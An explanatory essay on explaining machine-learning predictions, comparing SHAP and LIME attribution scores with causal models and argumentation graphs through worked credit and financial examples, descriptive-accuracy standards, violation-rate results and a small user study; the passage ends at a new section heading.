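# Explaining machine-learning predictions with causal models and argumentation, compared with feature attribution

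## Attribution scores, causal models and argument graphs

A machine-learning predictor takes a list of inputs, such as an applicant's income, debts and age, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. Many predictors are too complicated to understand by reading them, so researchers in explainable AI build separate methods that explain single predictions after the fact. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are the best-known examples. A much smaller line of research starts from causal relations, either among the variables in the data or inside the predictor, and presents them as arguments that support or attack the outcome. Researchers don't yet know whether this helps people more than a list of numbers does or, if it does, whether the benefit comes from the causal relations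 or the arguments.

### Four meanings of "why"

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary lender called the Old Boys' Club Bank. The bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank rejects her. When she asks why, she could mean any of four things.

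- Which inputs moved the output? Feature attribution addresses this. For Alice, SHAP puts roughly half the responsibility on her gender and half on her credit.
- By what route? The bank stopped at her gender and never looked at her credit score, so the score played no part.
- What would have changed the outcome? Being a man would not have, because the bank would then have checked her score and rejected her for it. A better score would not have either, because nobody would have looked at it. She needed both changes at once.
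- Why this outcome and not another? That depends on the other. If Alice is comparing herself with a man who has good credit and got a loan, both differences matter. If she wants to know why the bank refused her without even a credit check, the answer is her gender alone.

These four answers conflict. An answer to the third question is called a counterfactual explanation. It states which changes to the input would have changed the prediction. When the explanation is meant to advise the person on what to do next, the task is called algorithmic recourse, which *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes as finding the easiest changes that would reverse an unfavourable prediction.

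Philosophers and psychologists had worked on the fourth question long before there were machine-learning predictions to explain. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things, and criticised most research on explainable AI for relying on the researchers' own intuitions instead. The finding Miller stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one event happened rather than another, and Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls this other event the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but the right answer depends on it. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

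An applicant might contrast her refusal with an approval, with her neighbour's approval, or with her own approval last year, and each contrast requires different facts to explain it. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, separate these three types and add a fourth, the plain question with no foil, which people ask mostly out of curiosity. So not everyone accepts that every "why" question is contrastive.

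A foil is an alternative outcome, whereas the counterfactual that matters for causation is an alternative cause, such as an event not having occurred. Some direct evidence that people imagine such counterfactuals comes from an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, reported by Miller, in which participants watched two balls collide and judged what the outcome would have been without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that they traced the path the ball would have taken. *Semantics and explanation (2020)* links foils and counterfactuals by describing a counterfactual explanation as contrastive, because it identifies the input changes that would have led to an alternative outcome.

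The review also reports that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes, selected from many, and that they find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless they are told the cause behind it. Irrelevant detail can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both groups. A bar chart of twenty features or an argument graph with twenty nodes could have the same effect.

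This research only partly supports causal methods. Miller holds that extracting and displaying a causal chain is causal attribution, which is not yet an explanation, and that lay users of most AI models could not be expected to interpret the chain. Argumentation gets some support from Antaki and Leudar, who found that most statements people make while explaining back up a claim. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation to a listener who knows that the water is hot, and an argument to one who doubts it. A refused applicant knows the outcome but may doubt that it was right, so she might want both an explanation and an argument. Miller reasonably argues that software should explain things the way people do, but these experiments studied only people explaining things to other people.

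### How SHAP and LIME arrive at their numbers

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the SHAP value from a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out a payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

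Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features fixed at the applicant's values, and *v(S)* is the predictor's average output when the other features vary. The square bracket is the shift in that average when feature *i* is fixed too. The fraction in front, the coalition weight, is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature sets and 1/3 for the pair.

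The scores and the average output *v(∅)* sum exactly to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that these are the only additive scores with this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the predictor changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

In Alice's case, if an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and a quarter of applicants are men with good credit, then the average *v(∅)* is 0.25. Fixing gender at "woman", credit at "bad", or both brings the average to 0. Gender's score is half of (0 − 0.25) plus half of (0 − 0), which is −0.125, and credit's score is the same.

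The split is even because the bank's rule, judged by its inputs and outputs, is "approve men with good credit", which treats the two inputs alike. A second bank could check credit first and ask about gender only if the credit is good. It would give every applicant the same answer as the first bank, but it would have rejected Alice because of her credit. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs must return the same explanation for both banks. Even without averaging, SHAP could not show which route a bank took, because input–output behaviour does not contain that information. A better estimator therefore seems unable to close this gap.

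The background distribution supplies values for the varying features. In practice, it is a finite table of past cases. The software keeps the applicant's values for the features in *S*, copies the rest from each row in turn, runs the predictor, and averages the outputs. The choice of table can reverse the sign of a feature's score even when the predictor, the applicant and the output stay the same. For a linear predictor with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose that a credit score rises by 2 points for each thousand of income, and that the applicant earns 40,000. The SHAP value of her income is −20 against a background of all applicants, who average 50,000, and +20 against a background of refused applicants, who average 30,000.

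Neither number is wrong. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations (2021)* notes that a Shapley value explains an input in contrast to a distribution of background points, and that the choice of distribution tends to be arbitrary. The analyst picks this distribution, and the person asking for the explanation usually has no say. The analyst must also choose how to apply Shapley's formula to the predictor. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several ways of doing this and find that they give very different results. In their view, this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice.

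Sampling also adds noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the trained predictor and the applicant fixed and redrew a background of 100 rows. For one refused applicant, two runs had no top-three features in common. How often the rankings change depends heavily on the data. With one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two small datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. Some of the variation may come from the software's sampling of the sets *S*, which the experiment did not fully control.

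LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar list of numbers by a different method. It makes thousands of variants of the input by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the predictor on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, in which variants close to the original count for more and only a handful of features may have non-zero weights. The explanation consists of those feature weights. In the paper's example, a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If the predictor is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear model, although a poor fit on the variants gives some warning of this. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME sets its closeness weights by rule of thumb, so its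 scores can violate local accuracy or consistency. With a particular choice of closeness weights, the same regression yields Shapley values.

### Causal models and the do operator

A causal model can tell the two banks apart. It consists of variables together with equations that say how each one follows from its direct causes, its parents. Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, write it as a triple ⟨*U*, *V*, *E*⟩. *U* contains the outside (exogenous) variables, whose values come from beyond the model. *V* contains the inside (endogenous) variables, and *E* contains an equation for each of those. For the Old Boys' Club Bank the outside variables are gender and credit, and two equations are enough:

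- failed check = man AND bad credit
- loan = man AND NOT failed check

An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations as they are. Alice is a woman with bad credit, so "failed check" is false and "loan" is false. Under do(man = true), "failed check" becomes true, so she still gets no loan. This result made it seem that gender did not cause the refusal. But Alice did not actually fail a check, and under do(man = true) and do(failed check = false) together, she gets the loan. If her credit is changed to good instead, with "failed check" still held at false, the bank refuses her because she is not a man. So her gender, not her credit, caused the refusal. Urbaniak and colleagues take this method of varying one factor while holding part of the actual situation fixed from the theory of actual causality.

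For the second bank, the equations swap roles, and the same procedure identifies her credit as the cause. The two banks share one table of inputs and outputs, but their causal models differ, so the procedure gives different answers. Somebody has to supply the equations, which can come from an expert, from the predictor's own code or, in part, from causal discovery (inferring a causal graph from data). If the equations are wrong, the route will be wrong too, and the explanation may show no sign of the error.

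Setting a variable also differs from observing it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a predictor that returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are 0 or 1, equally often, and in the data they always agree. Take the case where both are 1. Anyone who observes that the second input is 1 can infer that the first is 1 as well. So if SHAP fills in the varying features only from cases that match the fixed ones, the ignored input gets a score of 1/4. If SHAP fills them in without regard to the fixed ones, the ignored input gets 0, as it should. The second way amounts to an intervention on the predictor's inputs:

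$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the features outside *S*, drawn from their ordinary joint distribution. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP in the first way and used the second as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right definition all along.

Urbaniak and colleagues' criticism that SHAP attributes by correlation is fair for the version that draws from matching cases. The other version measures the effects of interventions, so it is causal in that narrow sense, but it leaves out any step between input and output and any influence of one feature on another, as when a new job raises both income and savings.

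### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues state that their interventions concern only the computer, where inputs cause the output regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. An input is a cause in the model if changing it alters the predictor's output, while a factor is a cause in the world if changing it alters the real outcome. The causes in the model can be completely different from those in the world.

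Suppose a lender's predictor uses the applicant's postcode. Low pay leads people to live in cheaper districts and also makes them likelier to default, but the district itself has no effect on repayment. Then do(postcode = a richer district) raises the applicant's score, but if she actually moves there with the same pay and debts, her likelihood of default does not change. A large SHAP value for postcode would describe this predictor accurately but would be a poor guide to what affects repayment. Conversely, losing a job may well cause a default, but the prediction does not change if no input reflects the job loss.

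*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse (2021)* observes that predictors exploit every useful association with the target, whatever its causal basis. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (2019)* discusses a credit model that uses whether the applicant's name appears in their email address. The link might run through employment, though that is only a hypothesis. If a lender explained a refusal by writing "your name was not part of your email address", the reason would be true, but the applicant could do nothing sensible with it. Repeated overdrafts do not directly cause default on a long-term loan either, but an applicant who reads about them can guess at the underlying problem and work on it.

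The distinction matters for recourse because some actions win acceptance without improving the applicant's real situation. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, say that recommending such actions means recommending that applicants fool the predictor. Avasarala and colleagues give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Once enough applicants do this, the predictor becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the advice stops working.

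The kind of cause a person needs depends on her goal. She needs causes in the model to contest the decision or show that the lender discriminated, but causes in the world to become someone who can repay. This is a problem for any method that takes its causal model from the data and is then used to explain the predictor. Its explanations may describe the world very well yet lack descriptive accuracy, which is the property of matching how the predictor works.

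### Arguments, attacks and strengths

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to reason about disputes that ignores what the arguments say and looks only at which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. Here is one with three arguments about a loan:

- *a*: The bank should lend, because the applicant's salary covers the repayments.
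- *b*: The salary is unreliable, because her contract ends in March.
- *c*: Her employer has already renewed the contract.

Argument *c* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *a*. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another, so the empty set, {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*} and {*a*, *c*} are all conflict-free. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and contains an attacker of every argument that attacks one of its members. The sets {*a*} and {*b*} are not admissible, because *a* does not attack *b* and *b* does not attack *c*. The set {*a*, *c*} is admissible because *c* defends *a* by attacking *b*.

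An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together under one of several rules. A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and a preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have no stable extension, and semi-stable extensions can be used for those instead. In the example, every rule gives {*a*, *c*}, so the decision is to lend.

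The rules agree because the graph has no loops. One could argue that *b* contradicts *c* as much as *c* contradicts *b*, and add an attack from *b* to *c*. The graph then has two preferred extensions, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*}, and its grounded extension is empty. A bold reader may accept either preferred extension, but a cautious reader, who accepts only arguments that appear in both, accepts none. The set of arguments that an explanation reports as "winning" therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on the arguments.

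A bipolar argumentation framework has a second kind of arrow, for support. We can add a support from *c* to *a* in the one-way version, since a renewed contract is a reason to lend in its own right. A gradual semantics gives each argument a strength instead of labelling it in or out. Often each argument starts with a base score, which a rule adjusts for the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters. When an argument has at most one attacker and one supporter, one such rule multiplies the base score by 1 − *m* if attack exceeds support by *m*, and moves the base score a fraction *m* of the way up to 1 if support exceeds attack by *m*.

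Let the base scores be 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*. No argument attacks or supports *c*, so it keeps its score of 0.8. Its attack lowers *b* to 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12. Argument *a* has support of 0.8 from *c* and an attack of 0.12 from *b*, a difference of 0.68, so its score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84. Without *c*, *b* returns to 0.6 and *a* falls to 0.2. A reader can see from the graph that *c* helps *a* both directly and by weakening *b*.

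Someone has to choose the base scores, which is also a concern with SHAP's background distribution. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) reviews a text classifier by Carstens and Toni in which the base scores can come from the confidence of an ordinary machine-learning classifier.

### What the two ingredients could add to a score

A causal model could add to attribution scores the paths by which features affect a prediction and the effects of changing those features. The example of the two banks shows why a score cannot reveal the paths, and the postcode example shows why it matters whether a change happens in the predictor or in the applicant's life. Neither benefit requires arguments. An analyst could draw the causal path as a plain diagram or describe it in a sentence.

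Argumentation could add reasons for and against an output, and a rule for weighing them. The reasons are less new than they sound, because attribution scores already have signs. In *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues grant that SHAP can be seen as identifying reasons for and against an output. If every input is connected only to the outcome, with a plus or a minus, the argument graph shows no more than a bar chart of the scores would. It shows more when arguments bear on other arguments, as *c* does on *b*, because someone who disputes one reason can then trace how the others are affected.

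How far an argument graph can be trusted depends on how closely it matches the predictor. Čyras and colleagues distinguish graphs that capture the explained system one-to-one from graphs that capture only part of it to be easier to understand. In a partial graph, an arrow may not correspond to anything the predictor does.

An explanation can use causal information without presenting it as an argument, and an argument need not be causal, so an experiment in which causal arguments outperform SHAP does not by itself show which of the two features helped. Separating them would require a third group of participants who see the same causal information without the argumentative form. Even simpler comparisons are scarce. The 2024 review lists the lack of user studies on the presumed benefits of argumentation as a crucial gap.

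## A financial classifier in which SHAP credits a feature that changes nothing

In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) give an example of a predictor with only sixteen possible inputs, small enough to write out in full so that anyone can check an explanation against it. For one input, SHAP gives a feature a positive score although changing that feature does not change the output. They use the example to argue for stricter standards of descriptive accuracy and propose a kind of argument graph that meets them.

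### Two predictions in a chain

The four features are a company's share price trend (*s*), devaluation of the currency (*d*), a healthy housing market (*h*) and a negative news cycle (*n*). Each is either plus or minus. The classifier first predicts *c*, a drop in consumer confidence, from *d*, *h* and *n*. It then predicts *e*, a problematic external event, from *s* and *c*. The second step receives only the predicted value of *c*, plus or minus, not its probability.

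| *d* | *h* | *n* | Predicted *c* | P(*c* = +) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 0.60 |
| + | + | − | − | 0.35 |
| + | − | + | + | 1 |
| + | − | − | + | 0.60 |
| − | + | + | + | 0.60 |
| − | + | − | − | 0 |
| − | − | + | + | 1 |
| − | − | − | − | 0.35 |

| *s* | Predicted *c* | Predicted *e* | P(*e* = +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.60 |
| + | − | − | 0 |
| − | + | + | 1 |
| − | − | − | 0.35 |

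The predicted values of *c* follow the rule *c* = *n* OR (*d* AND NOT *h*). This means *c* is predicted to be true if there is bad news, or if there is a devaluation and the housing market is unhealthy. The predicted value of *e* always equals that of *c*, so the share price affects only the prediction's probability.

When all four features are plus, the classifier predicts *e* = + with probability 0.60. The next table shows each feature's SHAP score for that prediction and what happens if only that feature changes.

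| Feature | SHAP score for *e* | P(*e* = +) after changing this feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | −0.20 | 1 |
| *d* | +0.03 | 0.60 |
| *h* | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| *n* | +0.25 | 0 |

SHAP scores devaluation (*d*) as a weak reason for the prediction, but the probability is still 0.60 without it. (The article's text gives 1, which doesn't match its table.) Albini and colleagues single out *d*, but the healthy housing market (*h*) has the same problem. SHAP counts it against the prediction, and removing it changes nothing either.

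### Where the 0.03 comes from

A uniform background, in which all sixteen inputs are equally likely, reproduces all four published scores, so the score of *d* can be worked out by hand. For most sets *S* of features already fixed, fixing *d* at plus has no effect on *c*. Once *n* is fixed at plus, *c* is plus whatever *d* is. Once *h* is fixed at plus, "*d* AND NOT *h*" is false, so *c* depends on *n* alone. Fixing *d* can therefore matter only when *S* is the empty set or {*s*}.

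With nothing fixed, *c* is plus in five cases out of eight. Fixing *d* at plus makes it six out of eight, a rise of 1/8. Moving *c* from minus to plus raises P(*e* = +) by 0.60 if *s* is plus and by 0.65 if *s* is minus, or 0.625 on average. The shift for the empty set is therefore 1/8 × 0.625 = 0.078, and the shift for {*s*} is 1/8 × 0.60 = 0.075. With four features, the coalition weights are 1/4 for the empty set and 1/12 for a set of one, so

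$$\phi_d = \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.078 + \tfrac{1}{12}\times 0.075 = 0.026$$

which rounds to the published 0.03. All of it comes from hypothetical cases with no bad news and a weak housing market, since those are the only cases in which devaluation decides anything. The actual input is the opposite on both counts.

### Whether the score is a mistake

A defender of SHAP can reply that the 0.03 is correct. SHAP measures how much a feature shifts the expected output on average, over many cases that differ in which other features are known. For example, someone who knows nothing about the other three features should raise their estimate of P(*e* = +) from 0.57 to 0.64 on learning of a devaluation. SHAP would have given *d* a zero if devaluation never affected the output, but it does for some inputs.

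This reply is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't help a reader who takes the score as a statement about the case at hand. Albini and colleagues imagine a patient whose predicted risk of a disease is high, with an explanation that mentions a high blood test value. The patient changes their habits to lower it. If the prediction would have been the same with a low value, the patient may find this out and stop trusting the system, even if the diagnosis was correct, or may never find out and keep trusting an explanation that misled them.

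An analyst can also use SHAP to answer the patient's question by choosing a suitable background. Suppose the background for the financial example contains only four rows, each differing from the actual input in one feature. Only that feature can receive credit from the row. The scores become −0.10 for *s*, +0.15 for *n*, and exactly 0 for *d* and *h*. So the misleading credit came from averaging over distant cases, and the analyst can remove it without a causal model or an argument graph.

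But changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. The Old Boys' Club Bank refused Alice, who needed to change both her gender and her credit to be approved. An explanation that lists only inputs that make a difference when changed alone would include neither, leaving her with no explanation, whereas SHAP gave some weight to each.

### Three forms of descriptive accuracy

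Albini and colleagues define three standards that apply to a single prediction, in which the classifier has given some conclusion *C* its most probable value, ω.

- **Naive descriptive accuracy:** for every feature in the explanation, at least one alternative value changes the probability of ω while the other features stay the same.
- **Dialectical descriptive accuracy:** every alternative value of a positive reason lowers the probability of ω, and every alternative value of a negative reason raises it.
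- **Structural descriptive accuracy:** every link in the explanation is also a link in the classifier, according to a list of which variables feed directly into which.

In symbols, if *x* is the actual input and *x′* is any input that differs from it only in feature *i*, the dialectical standard requires

$$P(C=\omega \mid x) > P(C=\omega \mid x')$$

when *i* is a positive reason, and the reverse when *i* is a negative one. The idea comes from gradual argumentation semantics, in which a supporter should strengthen what it supports and an attacker should weaken it. Any explanation that meets the dialectical standard also meets the naive one.

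The SHAP explanation of *e* fails the naive and dialectical standards on *d* and *h*. It fails the structural standard on *d*, *h* and *n*, because only *s* and *c* feed directly into *e*. The structural failure is less serious than it sounds, because a bar next to "negative news" shows the size of an effect and doesn't imply a direct link. A reader who knows how to read SHAP charts won't learn the effect's route from the bar, but won't be misled about it either.

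For a feature with two values, the dialectical standard adds only a check on the direction of the effect, but it is much stricter for features with more values. Suppose a lender's classifier puts the probability of repayment at 0.50 for applicants in their twenties, 0.70 for those in their thirties and 0.75 for those in their forties, all else being equal. A 35-year-old applicant's age can be neither a positive nor a negative reason for the prediction, because being younger would lower the probability and being older would raise it. The standard will often exclude features whose values are in the middle of a range, however much they affect the prediction.

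None of the three standards requires an explanation to be complete, so an empty explanation meets all of them. Albini and colleagues consider also requiring that anything an explanation omits be irrelevant, but they leave this for later work because an explanation may reasonably omit minor features.

### Scoring links instead of features

One way to meet the structural standard is to apply SHAP to each step of the chain separately. The paper calls this SDA-SHAP, and the same procedure with LIME is SDA-LIME. In the financial example, the first step gives the links into *c* scores of +0.04 for *d*, −0.19 for *h* and +0.18 for *n*. The second gives the links into *e* scores of −0.19 for *s* and +0.31 for *c*. (Shapley Flow, another method that scores links, measures how much of the final output flows along each one rather than its local influence.)

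The reader can now see from the structure that news affects *e* through consumer confidence, but devaluation still gets credit. When *h* and *n* are plus, P(*c* = +) is 0.60 with or without a devaluation, so the 0.04 again comes from averaging over other cases.

The remedy that Albini and colleagues propose is the dialectically accurate relational explanation, or DARX. It starts from the classifier's own links and tests each of them. If every alternative value of the first variable makes the second variable's current value less probable, the link becomes a support. If every alternative makes it more probable, the link becomes an attack. Any other link disappears. The reinforcement explanations that Rago, Baroni and Toni read off causal models rest on a related idea. For the all-plus input, the tests come out as follows:

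- *n* supports *c*, because without bad news P(*c* = +) falls from 0.60 to 0.35.
- *h* attacks *c*, because without a healthy housing market P(*c* = +) rises from 0.60 to 1.
- *c* supports *e*, because without a drop in confidence P(*e* = +) falls from 0.60 to 0.
- *s* attacks *e*, because with the opposite share price trend P(*e* = +) rises from 0.60 to 1.

Devaluation correctly has no link. The result is a bipolar argumentation framework, but it takes little from argumentation theory beyond the two kinds of arrow and the idea that each should have a consistent effect. It has no base scores, strengths or extensions. An analyst could run the same test on a SHAP chart and delete the bars that fail.

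### Correct links, misleading path

Removing the healthy housing market leaves P(*e* = +) at 0.60. A reader of this graph will probably expect the probability to rise, because the housing market attacks *c* and *c* supports *e*.

This happens because the classifier passes on only the predicted value of *c*. Changing *h* raises the probability of *c* = + from 0.60 to 1, but the prediction was already plus, so the second step receives the same input. Although both arrows are accurate, the path they form leads the reader to the same false conclusion about housing as SHAP's −0.05 did. Changing each input and checking the final output would reveal the error with little computation, but none of the three standards requires this test for a path.

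Alice's case raises a different difficulty because her bank's rule has an intermediate step, "failed check". Albini and colleagues describe their test in words as holding fixed the other variables that play a role in the conclusion. Under that description, the test agrees with the earlier analysis of actual causes. With "failed check" held at false, her gender supports the refusal. The link from "failed check" disappears because the bank refuses a woman either way.

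The formula in the paper gives a different result because it reruns the whole classifier when an input changes. Changing Alice's gender then makes her fail the check, and the bank still refuses her, so the link from gender disappears too. This difference doesn't show up in the financial example because none of its features feeds into both *c* and *e*. Anyone who implements the method has to choose a version, and for a bank like Alice's, that choice determines whether she gets an explanation.

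### Violation rates on real data

Albini and colleagues next measured how often the attribution methods break the three standards on seven datasets and ready-made networks. Five of the classifiers are Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on others, or chains of such networks. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* that people have trouble understanding these models, even though they count as transparent. The other two classifiers are chains of decision trees. Each figure below is the percentage of reasons in an explanation that break a standard, averaged over 100 samples and rounded to a whole number. The order is naive / structural / dialectical for SHAP and LIME, and naive / dialectical for the link-by-link versions, which meet the structural standard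 by design.

| Dataset | Classifier | SHAP | LIME | SDA-SHAP | SDA-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Naive Bayes | 0 / 0 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 17 | same as SHAP | same as LIME |
| German credit | Naive Bayes | 0 / 0 / 55 | 0 / 0 / 50 | same as SHAP | same as LIME |
| California housing | Tree-augmented naive Bayes | 0 / 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 / 17 | same as SHAP | same as LIME |
| Insurance | Chain of Bayesian networks | 0 / 67 / 79 | 60 / 89 / 93 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 43 |
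| Child | Chain of Bayesian networks | 0 / 71 / 75 | 64 / 90 / 91 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 21 |
| HELOC | Chain of decision trees | 52 / 100 / 94 | 62 / 100 / 98 | 26 / 78 | 31 / 82 |
| LendingClub | Chain of decision trees | 16 / 100 / 94 | 73 / 100 / 99 | 0 / 52 | 0 / 58 |

DARX would score zero in every column, but only because its definition excludes any link that would break a standard.

The naive figures show how often an explanation credits a feature whose change makes no difference, as in the financial example. SHAP never does this on five of the seven datasets. It does so often on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, and sometimes on the LendingClub loans, both of which use decision trees. A tree ignores every feature that it doesn't test on the path a case takes, which is probably why so many single changes have no effect there. SHAP's failure rate therefore depends heavily on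 the type of classifier. LIME does much worse, with between 60% and 73% of its reasons failing on each of the four chained classifiers.

The dialectical figures look worse for SHAP, but they combine two kinds of failure. SHAP may give a feature the wrong sign, or it may give a sign to a feature for which neither sign would pass, like the age of the 35-year-old applicant. Results from an earlier paper by the same group can separate the two for one dataset. *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) applied the same every-alternative test to a naive Bayes classifier for the Shuttle data. The test kept 83.6% of the links. SHAP agreed with the kept links in 83.6% of all cases, so it had the right sign on every link that could have one. The 16.4% of links that the test dropped matches SHAP's 16% violation rate in the later paper. On this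 dataset, the strict graph shows the same signs as SHAP for the links it keeps, but it omits about a sixth of the links and gives no magnitudes.

SHAP can give a feature the wrong sign in more complicated networks. Rago and colleagues found a case in Child, a network for diagnosing disease in newborns, where SHAP counted the patient's age in favour of the diagnosis, although changing the age could make the diagnosis more probable.

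On the four chained classifiers, SDA-SHAP, which works link by link, has a dialectical failure rate well below SHAP's, at 21% compared with 75% on Child and 78% compared with 94% on HELOC. The comparison is rough because the percentages cover different sets of links. The improvement comes from using the classifier's structure, and the strict test then removes the remaining failures. Neither step depends on argumentation, or on drawing the result as supports and attacks.

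The structure describes the classifier, not the world. Rago and colleagues say that their influences are causal with respect to the classifier, and that any bias in the data will carry over into them. The arrows can even point the opposite way from real causes. In a naive Bayes classifier for diagnosis, the network's arrows run from the disease to its symptoms, but the explanation reverses them because the classifier infers the disease from the symptoms. An arrow from "fever" to "flu" in the explanation correctly shows that the classifier uses fever to predict flu, but it doesn't mean that fever causes flu.

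### How much the strict test removes

The test rejects every link without a consistent direction, so it can also discard a lot of useful information. Rago and colleagues warn that an explanation may be empty, especially if the variables have many possible values. Their strict version kept about 52% of the links on the German credit data and only about 16% on Emotions, a dataset with 72 features and six labels. It kept all the links on a dataset of congressional votes, where every variable has two values.

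They also offer a milder version that compares the current value with the average of the alternatives, weighted by how common each one is. If applicants in their twenties and forties are equally common, the average for the 35-year-old's alternatives is 0.625. Her 0.70 is higher, so her age becomes a positive reason. The milder version keeps every link on the German data, but 18.5% of the changes they sampled go against the stated direction, compared with 19.8% for SHAP and 20.8% for LIME. (The 2023 figures for SHAP and LIME on these data are much higher, at 55% and 50%, probably because a single bad alternative is enough to fail a reason there.) So the method loses most of its advantage over SHAP and LIME when its explanations have to cover as many features as theirs.

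The method also requires some arbitrary choices. It needs no background distribution, which removes one source of disagreement between analysts, but it works only with a finite list of values, so somebody has to divide continuous features such as age or loan amount into bands. In the 2020 experiments, the German data had ten bands each for age and loan amount. The researchers chose the bands for another dataset by manual trial because these performed better than the automatic ones. Narrower bands create more alternatives, and a link can fail on any of them, so a feature might appear in the explanation with three bands and vanish with ten.

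The running cost, on the other hand, is a clear advantage. If one prediction takes time $t_p$ and variable $V_i$ has $|\Omega_{V_i}|$ possible values, the time for a DARX is at most proportional to

$$t_p \sum_i |\Omega_{V_i}|$$

so it grows in line with the total number of values. In the experiments, $t_p$ ranged from 3 microseconds to 436 milliseconds. For the Child network, Rago and colleagues needed fewer than 60 predictions for each explanation, while LIME used 5,000 by default. Their method also involves no sampling, so two runs on the same case give the same result, unlike SHAP runs with freshly drawn backgrounds.

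### What people expected a plus sign to mean

Albini and colleagues tested whether the dialectical standard fits people's intuitions. They recruited 72 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 40 (56%) passed the attention checks. The task used the Shuttle data and a classifier that recommends a control mode from six features, including wind strength, sky condition and the size of the altimeter error.

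Each participant answered six questions. Each question showed a DARX with the predicted probability of the recommendation, for example 0.979 for "automatic". It then showed the same graph with one more reason, either a green arrow with a plus sign or a red arrow with a minus sign, and asked what would happen to the probability. Participants could answer that it would increase, decrease or stay the same, or choose "I don't know". Most answers were as expected, an increase for a green arrow and a decrease for a red one. For both colours, the result differed from a 50–50 split (*p* far below 0.001). Participants who answered more consistently were also more likely to give the expected answers.

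This is reasonable evidence for the standard. If people read a plus sign as "this makes the outcome more probable", a plus sign on a feature that has no effect, or makes the outcome less probable, will mislead them. The evidence therefore supports the complaint about SHAP's +0.03 for devaluation, at least where people see only the sign.

The study is much weaker evidence that the graphs are useful. A participant could answer every question correctly from the colour of the arrow, without knowing anything about shuttles or the classifier. Nobody had to predict the classifier's output on a new case, notice an error or decide whether to follow the recommendation. No group saw SHAP or LIME explanations, and people would presumably read a green bar marked "plus" the same way as a green arrow. The question also differed slightly from the standard, since participants judged the effect of adding a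 reason to a picture rather than the effect of changing a feature's value.

The dataset also limits the result, because the Shuttle classifier has no intermediate steps. Every arrow ran straight from a feature to the recommendation, so participants never had to follow a path like the one from housing through consumer confidence to *e*. Albini and colleagues would like to test the structural standard too, but say they would need participants who can appreciate the classifier's structure.

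## Attribution scores computed with a causal graph

Several researchers have tried to fix attribution scores by adding only a causal graph of the features to the calculation. The output is still a list of numbers. Their methods give different scores even on a problem with two features.

### One coin, several answers

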